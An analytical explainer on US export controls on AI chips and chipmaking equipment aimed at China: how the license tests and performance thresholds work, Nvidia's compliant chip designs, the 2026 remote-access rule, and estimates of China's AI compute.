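# Export restrictions on critical technologies and the openings they leave for rivals

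## What export restrictions are for and how they can help a rival

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government license. States have long used such rules to keep arms, and the means of making them, away from enemies. The United States now also uses them to stay ahead of China in semiconductors and the artificial intelligence (AI) that runs on them. Since 2018 it has restricted a growing range of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and in June 2026 it also restricted AI models.

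An export restriction can help the rival it was meant to hold back. A customer who cannot buy from an American firm may buy from a supplier in another country, or the customer's own country may learn to make the product. Meanwhile, the American firm has less income to spend on its next design. Congress and presidents have considered for decades how to balance security against export competitiveness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

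### Licenses and dual-use technology

Most of the goods in dispute are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. A chip that trains a translation program can also train a program that picks out targets in satellite images. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* are broad. An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology, and technology includes the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. An engineer in California who gives controlled source code to a colleague on a temporary work visa has exported it, even if the code never leaves the country.

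Before shipping, exporters must know what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), or BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls. BIS sorts items by their technical characteristics into numbered classes on the Commerce Control List, and a chart shows which classes need a license for which country. Most items need no license, as the University of Pittsburgh's *Export Commercial or Dual Use Items (EAR)* explains. But even a low-technology consumer good may need one if the buyer or the purpose worries the government. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations to which controlled exports need a license. It can still approve particular sales to them, and it has approved many to listed Chinese firms.

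Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls can also apply to goods that foreign firms make abroad with US technology. A chip factory in Taiwan that uses American tools may therefore need a US license to supply a customer in China.

Congress set out the purposes of export controls in 2018, in a policy statement in the U.S. Code that contains a trade-off between military and economic goals. Controls are meant to preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States, but the government may use them only after fully considering their effect on the economy. The statement also says that technological leadership requires American firms to be competitive in world markets. It adds that controls work best when several countries apply them together, and that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when the same item is widely available from foreign sources.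 Specialists use the term "foreign availability" for whether the restricted country can get a comparable product from someone else. The law gives no formula for weighing these considerations.

### The security case for denial

The argument for denial begins with the fact that commercial firms now develop much of the technology armed forces rely on, most plainly chips. *The power of control*, a 2023 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), notes that Russian weapons such as the Kh-101 cruise missile depend heavily on Western semiconductors. When BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, it argued that they would improve the speed and accuracy of Chinese military planning and logistics, and would help China build autonomous military systems and weapons of mass destruction.

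A government could in principle sell to civilian buyers and refuse military ones, and American policy long attempted this. USSC's talk *Emily Kilcrease, senior fellow at CNAS* describes a period when Washington tried to tell civilian from military users in China and allowed most commercial trade, as long as it felt sure the United States would stay one to two generations ahead. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which seeks to put commercial advances to military use, made that distinction harder to draw. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that Chinese industrial policies make it hard to tell which organizations are military, and that they require firms in strategic sectors to work with a partner tied to the government. BIS has also had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China. If officials cannot find out where a chip ends up, they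 can only decide whether to sell it to the country at all.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change of aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States had previously used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Under a sliding scale, the rival can keep buying older products as the frontier moves, because the leader's own progress maintains the distance. To keep the largest possible lead, the leader also has to slow the rival down.

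Some supporters also argue that the first country to build AI systems far beyond human ability might gain a decisive military advantage, so even a short lead at the right moment could matter enormously. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on technology policy, doubts most of this. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he argues that military-civil fusion is a vague label for something every modern army does, and in early 2026 he saw no evidence that any military had obtained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. His objection is fair for claims about present weapons but weaker against a policy that looks years ahead, and circumstances have changed since he wrote. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organizations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had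 put current systems at risk. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, directly links this warning to the flow of chips to China.

### Why AI chips are a natural target

Training and running AI models takes compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialized chips. Only a handful of firms design these chips, with the American company Nvidia well ahead of the rest, and even fewer can manufacture them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. The factories depend on chipmaking equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch companies, including lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Chip designers also need specialized software, and the finished processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory that very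 few firms produce. Some experts regard HBM as China's tightest bottleneck, according to the Congressional Research Service. A government that controls any one of these steps can hold up the whole supply chain, and the governments that control them are mostly American allies.

Chips also suit export controls because their processing power is easy to express as a number. The US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. Officials can set a threshold and exporters can check a chip's specification sheet against it, but designers can also use the threshold to make chips that fall just below it.

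### Three meanings of "technology gap"

Arguments about export controls often turn on a "gap", and people use the word for three quite different things.

Export restrictions are meant to preserve a country's lead, which is the time by which its technology is ahead of another country's. Secretary of State Marco Rubio expressed this aim when he told senators in June 2026 that America's lead over China "has to be sustained".

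An opening is a market or capability that a restriction leaves unserved and a rival can fill. If Nvidia is barred from selling to Chinese data centers, they become customers for Huawei, a Chinese company that makes competing chips. The opening can exist while the lead is still large, because a buyer with no access to the best chip will pay for a worse one.

Western countries already depend on the rival in some fields. In 2023 China processed more than 80 percent of the world's critical minerals, according to *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (Sullivan, 2023). American chip controls did not create this dependence, but it makes them riskier because Beijing can withhold minerals in return.

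People who warn that controls will "create a gap" may thus mean an opening for Huawei, while those who praise controls for "widening the gap" mean a longer American lead. The same rule can have both effects.

### How a restriction can backfire

Suppose the leading country reaches a capability in year L and the rival reaches it in year R, so the lead is R − L years. A restriction is meant to make R later. It loses value if something brings R forward again or if the restriction also makes L later. A control that delays the rival by two years and the leader by one adds only one year to the lead, before counting the cost to the leader's firms.

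Three routes mainly affect when the rival obtains the restricted capability. The first is leakage, in which the capability reaches the rival despite the restriction. This can happen through smugglers and shell companies, remote access (using chips in a foreign data center over a network, without importing them), or, for AI models, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The second is replacement by foreign suppliers, in which firms in countries without the same rule take over the sales that American firms gave up. The third is induced innovation in the restricted country, where firms gain customers who can no longer buy abroad and the government gains a reason to pay for research.

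Export restrictions can slow the leader's own progress, since a firm with fewer sales has less money to develop its next product. Buyers outside the restricted country who fear a sudden cut-off may also design American parts out of their products, or choose an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run and which no government can take back. The rival can also retaliate by restricting goods the leader needs, as China did when it answered American measures with controls on rare earths, metals essential to powerful magnets.

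Some of these effects weaken others. A Chinese company that can smuggle in Nvidia chips has less need of Huawei's, so heavy leakage makes the control less effective, but it also reduces the incentive to replace the restricted product and leaves Nvidia with some of the revenue. A critic who says both that the controls leak heavily and that they have given Huawei a captive market has to explain which effect is larger.

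### "Small yard, high fence"

The Biden administration responded to the risk of backfire by placing strict controls on a small set of technologies, an approach it called "small yard, high fence". The yard is the set of controlled items, and the fence is the controls themselves. Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) traces the image back to the Obama years. In a 2023 speech, Sullivan said the controls were limited to technology that "could tilt the military balance" and denied Beijing's charge that they were a "technology blockade".

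A year later he explained how officials chose what to put in the yard. The test in Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, has four parts:

- Which sensitive technologies are, or will become, foundational to national security?
- Where does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors will work hardest to erase, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
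- Do competitors have immediate substitutes, from their own industry or from third countries?
- How broad a coalition could Washington build around the control, and could it last?

The list covers substitution, dependence and whether allies will help. It has no separate question about how the control would affect American firms' research budgets, although the statute requires the government to consider competitiveness.

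Critics say the yard did not stay small. Triolo argues that the doctrine contradicts itself, because it promised narrow controls while treating computing, biotechnology and clean energy alike as matters of national security. This overreads the 2022 speech. Sullivan did call leadership in all three fields an imperative, but much of his program for them was investment at home, and he called for the largest possible lead only in technologies such as advanced chips. The Entity List is better evidence for the critics. The United States added about 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018 and about 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a 2026 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Many of the later additions punished firms for helping Russia evade controls, so the count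 overstates how much the technology restrictions grew. But those restrictions do face pressure to grow, because each time a firm designs a product to fall just under a threshold, officials must either accept the sale or extend the controls.

### The main camps

Those who want tighter controls would accept commercial losses to protect the US lead. Rubio has called controls on chipmaking equipment crucial to that lead. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the smuggling of Nvidia chips as damage to national security and wants stronger enforcement. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, as arguing that China will build a chip industry whatever Washington does, but that this will take many years and selling it chips in the meantime only helps it along. A few would go much further.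 In a Brookings collection, Oren Cass, of the think tank American Compass, replied to Sullivan's 2023 speech that the two economies needed to decouple.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the leading advocate of selling AI chips to China. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told a Senate committee on December 3 that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He accepts some limits for national security and says that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the greatest number. Within those limits, he wants to compete. He argues that a ban on all sales would push China to expand its own industry, while sales would keep its developers dependent on American products. Members of the Trump administration have backed this argument. Nvidia has an obvious stake in it, as Huang has put the Chinese AI market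 at $50 billion. Anthropic also has a stake, because it competes with Chinese model developers who need those chips.

Other critics of current policy, including CSIS, would keep export controls but narrow them and share them with allies. CSIS objects most to Washington's use of the controls as bargaining chips in trade talks since 2025, which it believes has made allies doubt that the rules serve security at all. ECFR argued in 2023 that Europeans needed their own policy on technology trade with China, or the United States would keep setting the terms for them. *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, quotes experts who say the curbs will hurt American companies and speed up Chinese alternatives.

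Huang and Amodei disagree largely about what China would have done without the controls. In 2014, four years before the main American tightening began, Beijing adopted a plan to build a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030, and ECFR traces the ideal of technological self-reliance back to Mao. The controls therefore did not create the ambition, though they may well have strengthened it. ECFR also records that Xi Jinping renewed the drive after Washington targeted the telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE in 2018, and CSIS argues that the restrictions won over Chinese companies and research bodies that had been less committed to doing without American technology. It is also unclear whether Beijing would accept the dependence that Huang's strategy relies on. After Washington licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in 2026, the Chinese government restricted them, according to a company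 filing cited by AsiaOne, though Beijing's caution may partly be a response to the earlier American cut-offs.

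## How the US rules on AI chips and chipmaking equipment work

Whether a company may ship an AI chip abroad depends on how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to, who is buying it and, in some cases, what the buyer plans to do with it. BIS has changed all of these tests since October 2022, often after companies found a lawful way around the old ones. The rules are therefore easiest to understand alongside the chips that Nvidia designed to comply with them.

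### From classification to license

An exporter first classifies the item under the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090, servers built around them under 4A090, and chipmaking machines under codes beginning with 3B. A chip that fits none of the strict codes can usually go to a civilian buyer in China without a license, so the exact wording of 3A090 is worth billions of dollars to the affected companies.

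The license rules also depend on the chip's destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important one for these rules is Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Macau is not in the group, but BIS treats it the same way. In October 2023 BIS extended the license requirement for advanced chips to all 22 embargoed countries, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The requirement came with a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse an application unless the exporter gives them a strong reason not to. Sellers also need a license for a second set of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but are more likely to get one.

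Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country. The requirement covers, for example, a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS later moved part of this requirement into a much larger rule, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the larger rule, which left some exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did, but only on May 31, 2026, a year after the announcement.

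The Entity List has a similar weakness, because it does not automatically cover listed firms' subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. For AI chips, the headquarters test covers most such subsidiaries. The gap matters more for ordinary parts and tools, which often need a license only when the buyer is on the list.

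The intended use can also trigger a license requirement for goods that would otherwise need none. A common vacuum pump may need a license if it is going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. The requirement applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the use, which US export law defines to include awareness of a high probability, so avoiding questions does not necessarily protect a seller.

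The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad. Without it, the controls would accomplish little, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. The version for AI chips, whose wording appears in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, covers a foreign-made item going anywhere in the world if it is the product of listed American software or technology and its performance puts it in a class such as 3A090. Since leading chip designers use American software and advanced factories use American machines, nearly every powerful AI chip meets the first condition, even one that Chinese engineers designed and no American firm helped to sell.

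### How BIS measures a chip

The formula for total processing performance in the US rules is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. The factor of 2 is there because each one consists of two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Manufacturers usually count both in their specification sheets, so those figures need no doubling. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

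*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's recent chips can skip part of the work when at least two of every four values in a block are zero. This doubles their speed, and marketing material often gives the doubled figure. TPP counts only the speed without this shortcut.

BIS added a second measure in October 2023:

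performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Its area is measured in square millimeters, and only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts toward it. BIS wanted this measure because a buyer could otherwise get the computing power of a large chip by combining many small, efficient ones, each with a TPP below the threshold.

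BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) combines the two measures into two classes for data center chips. A chip belongs to the stricter class, 3A090.a, if it meets either of these conditions:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 5.92

A second class, 3A090.b, covers chips somewhat below that level:

- TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, with performance density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92
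- TPP of at least 1,600, with performance density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92

For chips in the second class, an exporter can notify BIS instead of applying for a license. The government then has 25 days to decide whether the sale may proceed without a license, according to National Law Review (2023).

Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its die measures 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. Both figures are just above the main thresholds. Its successor, the H100, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, performs 296 trillion, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 at which the second class begins.

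| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | License |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | License | License |
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

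The density test also shaped the H20. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 has to spread its circuits over more than 740 square millimeters to keep its density below 3.2. Nvidia could not have sold the same performance on a small, cheap die without entering the second class. The 2023 rule thus makes a compliant chip both slow and expensive for its performance.

### Chips designed to fall below the line

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both a TPP of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips together, and slow links leave expensive processors waiting for data. BIS evidently hoped to stop China from building large training clusters while still allowing some other uses.

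The 2022 threshold was a poor way to hold back Chinese AI training. Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, an A100 with its links to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was an H100 with similarly slowed links. Both had the full processing power of the originals, and engineers could make up for part of the lost link speed by arranging the work so that chips communicated less. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that were close to the best in the world.

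BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023, which brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls. Nvidia gave the H20 85 percent less processing power than the H100 but could restore the links to full speed, because the rule no longer considered them. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100, at about 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. When a language model writes a reply, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory over and over, so memory speed often limits how fast it can write more than processing power does. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for running finished models.

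Consumer graphics cards are exempt from the license requirement if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300, so Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scored about 4,700.

Critics of the controls call such chips loopholes, and they are right about the H800. The H20 is harder to judge. It falls well short of the best AI chips but still takes business from Huawei, so it is roughly what the United States should allow if it wants to preserve its lead while leaving rivals as small an opening as possible. Whether the H20 was too good depends on how much running models matters compared with training them. Running them has mattered more since 2023, as more of the world's AI chips have gone to that use.

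### Equipment and memory

Controls on chips alone would protect Huawei from foreign competition in China. The controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep Huawei and its Chinese manufacturers from making enough chips to meet demand there.

The October 2022 rule set the basic limits. It restricted equipment for Chinese factories that make logic chips with three-dimensional transistors or at the 16- or 14-nanometer generation and below. It also covered factories that make flash memory with 128 or more layers, or DRAM (the working memory of computers) at 18 nanometers or below. Some machines needed a license because they were on the control list, while others needed one only if the exporter knew they would go to such a factory. American citizens and residents also needed a license to help these factories make advanced chips, even with foreign equipment. This mattered because chipmaking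 machines need constant servicing, often by the seller's engineers.

In October 2023 BIS added more types of machines and extended the requirements to 21 other embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 organizations in all, on the Entity List. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, now needed a license to supply these organizations.

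The next large package, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), came in December and restricted more equipment and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule covers memory faster than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter, which included every type of HBM then in production. Huawei could design a processor and have a Chinese foundry make it, but Chinese firms could not yet make much of the memory it needed.

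The same package created new foreign direct product rules for equipment. These can cover a machine built outside the United States if it contains chips made with American technology. The United States exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which make the most important foreign machines and have their own equipment controls. Such a rule can stop foreign suppliers from replacing American ones, but it works best against firms whose governments will accept it, and the exemptions suggest that Washington knew this.

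### The AI Diffusion Rule

By late 2024, officials were worried about chips reaching China through other countries and about where the world's largest data centers would be built. The Biden administration responded with a new rule five days before leaving office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world.

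The rule divided countries into three tiers. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies could buy with few limits. The allies included Britain, Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. China and the other embargoed countries remained shut out. The rest of the world, including Poland, India, Israel and Switzerland, faced quotas, normally 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Trusted companies could apply for a separate allocation that did not count against the host country's quota, according to BIS guidance. Small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, were exempt.

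The rule also created the first US control on the trained parameters, or weights, of AI models. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which few or no models had reached at the time, and exempted open-weight models.

Companies were to comply from May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and several US partners had objected to it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The quotas would have made smuggling harder, because a country with a small allocation has little to divert. They would also have given governments in the middle tier a good reason to look for another supplier, though nobody knows how many would have done so.

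### The H20 reversals

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below every published threshold. The requirement also applied to other chips with comparable memory or link speeds, the two features Nvidia had been free to improve. BIS can use such letters to require a license for a named product immediately, without publishing a new rule, so an exporter can lose a sale even if its product complies with the published thresholds.

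In July the government reversed itself and said it would grant the licenses. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, an unusual condition for a security control. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. A Chinese data center operator that had planned around the H20 saw the United States withdraw it and offer it again within about three months, though the chip had not changed.

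Washington went further in January 2026, when it moved sales to China of some chips, including the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it shrinks the performance gap between the best chips available with and without the controls from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Dividing the TPP of Nvidia's B300, a top chip of 2025, by that of the H20 and the H200 respectively gives the same figures, if the B300's TPP is taken as about 56,000. The B300 reaches that score with 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them, so for most training the gap was smaller than 23.6-fold. Even so, one change in licensing policy could close most of a gap that three years of rules had opened, at least for buyers who get licenses.

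### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent access to one remotely. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley. That reasoning made sense when the controls were mainly meant to stop the wrong people from getting hardware and code, but it fits AI chips badly because a developer in Shanghai can train a model on machines in Malaysia without importing them.

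BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order that replaced the term. Its main provision requires a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the exporter knows that the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS will review applications case by case.

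A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. The threshold does not rise as chips improve, so it equals only about 214 of the newer B300s, or three of the racks in which Nvidia sells them.

A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, a reasonable rate for training, would perform about 10^25 operations in a year. It would need a decade to reach the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted a model's weights. The 758-chip threshold therefore keeps a Chinese developer from training one of the largest models at a single rented site, while still allowing a lot of smaller work, such as running experiments and training modest models.

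The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers" to stop operators from staying below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Training one large model across them would be difficult, because the chips would have to exchange huge amounts of data over long distances. Running a finished model would be much easier, because each site could hold its own copy and answer requests independently. On this reading, the rule restricts training models more effectively than running them, as the TPP thresholds for chips did.

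It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power that separate customers rent. Ten small Chinese companies that each rent 100 H100s use about 15.8 million TPP in total, which is over the limit, but each company alone is far below it. Morrison Foerster says companies should send BIS comments on the method of aggregation, among other points. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for these customers from the rest.

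The control still applies after a chip's first sale. If a data center buys chips for European customers and later starts renting a large share of them to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain a license. The control also covers foreign servers that contain an American chip. Ordinary US export rules can exempt a foreign product with only a small proportion of American content, but the new rule has no such exemption.

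BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which video or product to show a user next. Chinese internet companies use them on an enormous scale, and BIS considers them less dangerous than systems that could assist with weapons or cyberattacks. But the chips that run a recommender can usually also train a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption will need to know what its customers are running, and cloud customers are sometimes reluctant to disclose this.

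Data centers that were already providing this much computing power before the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", so the immediate threat is to its supply of new chips. It is less clear whether its earlier business was legal. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", while Morrison Foerster considers several of the rule's statements about past remote access open to challenge. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have a fair complaint if the US government now treats that business as suspect.

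### Five more countries and the foundries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The government can add other countries later. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files certain reports.

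Suppose a Malaysian company wants 2,000 H100s for a data center in Johor. Its supplier needs a license, whoever the data center's customers are. If the company builds in Japan instead, the supplier doesn't need one unless it knows that more than 758 H100s' worth of computing power will go to a firm such as Alibaba. An American cloud company can build in Johor without the license required for Malaysia, but it still cannot rent that much computing power to Alibaba without permission.

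The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in all five countries. It may well reduce diversion, since BIS can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. But it also gives Southeast Asian governments that want their own computing industries a reason to consider Chinese chips. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements, or other penalties.

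A separate part of the rule covers foundries and chip packagers. A foundry may not know how a customer will use a design, and a front company could order chips for a firm on the Entity List. Since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries have had to presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process belongs to the strict class 3A090.a. They can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, if the designer meets certain criteria, or if a trusted packaging company confirms, for example, that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

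The November rule removes some of these routes for designers in places where AI chip imports need a US export license, unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer. Since the change for the five countries, this appears to include designers in Singapore and Malaysia. A start-up in either country with an ordinary chip may have to seek approval before a foundry will take its order. The rule makes it harder for Chinese firms to order advanced chips through a neighboring country, but it also places some burden on designers with no connection to China.

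The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, although the government had restricted Anthropic's models by a separate order in June 2026. The rule keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than BIS, according to the announcement by BIS (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS will still have to interpret the text and decide on license applications. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce issued the rule without first inviting public comment. Companies can send objections until January 19, 2027. News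 coverage up to December 2 mentioned no amendments.

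## How much computing power the restrictions withhold, and what that is worth

The controls on chips and chipmaking equipment have left China with roughly one-seventh as much computing power as the United States, and Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia. Even so, the best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by only about three months.

### How much AI compute China has

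China does not publish a count of its AI chips, so researchers estimate it, usually in H100-equivalents. A chip that does 8-bit arithmetic half as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses supply to estimate the total at about 2.8 million. A companion ChinaTalk article starts from the computing power that Chinese developers need to train their models and serve their users, and reaches almost the same number.

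The match between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The second is based on Chinese developers needing at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, and its total depends on the assumption that only a fifth of the country's chips are doing this work at any time. If the share were two-fifths, the total would fall to 1.4 million. ChinaTalk is confident of its figure only to within an order of magnitude.

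Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute vary too. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives China about 10 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022, including chips it makes itself, and the United States 72 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead and gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That count leaves out smuggled chips, which is a large omission. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

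Individual data centers are easier to check. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest, in Inner Mongolia. It estimates from the type, size and number of cooling units how much heat the buildings can shed, and so how much power the computers inside can draw, about 286 megawatts. It then uses estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips probably fill the buildings. The result is 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. If ChinaTalk's total is right, that one site has about 40 percent as much AI compute as all of China.

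### What limits China's own chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* also put the share at 4 percent for 2026, on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make 2 million chips, and projected a fall to 2 percent in 2027.

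Huawei relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC makes finer circuits with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's next chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

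A less mature process also ruins more chips. If defects land on a silicon wafer at random, the share of chips without one, called the yield, shrinks exponentially with the area of the chip:

yield = e^(−defect density × area)

In an example from Epoch, a defect density that leaves 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone chips working leaves only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter chips working. This is probably why Huawei used smaller dies in its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950. It has two dies of about 400 square millimeters, while its predecessor, the 910C, had two of about 665, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. At the defect density in Epoch's example, the smaller die would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 percent and give Huawei twice as much working silicon per wafer. But the 950 does 8-bit arithmetic only half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

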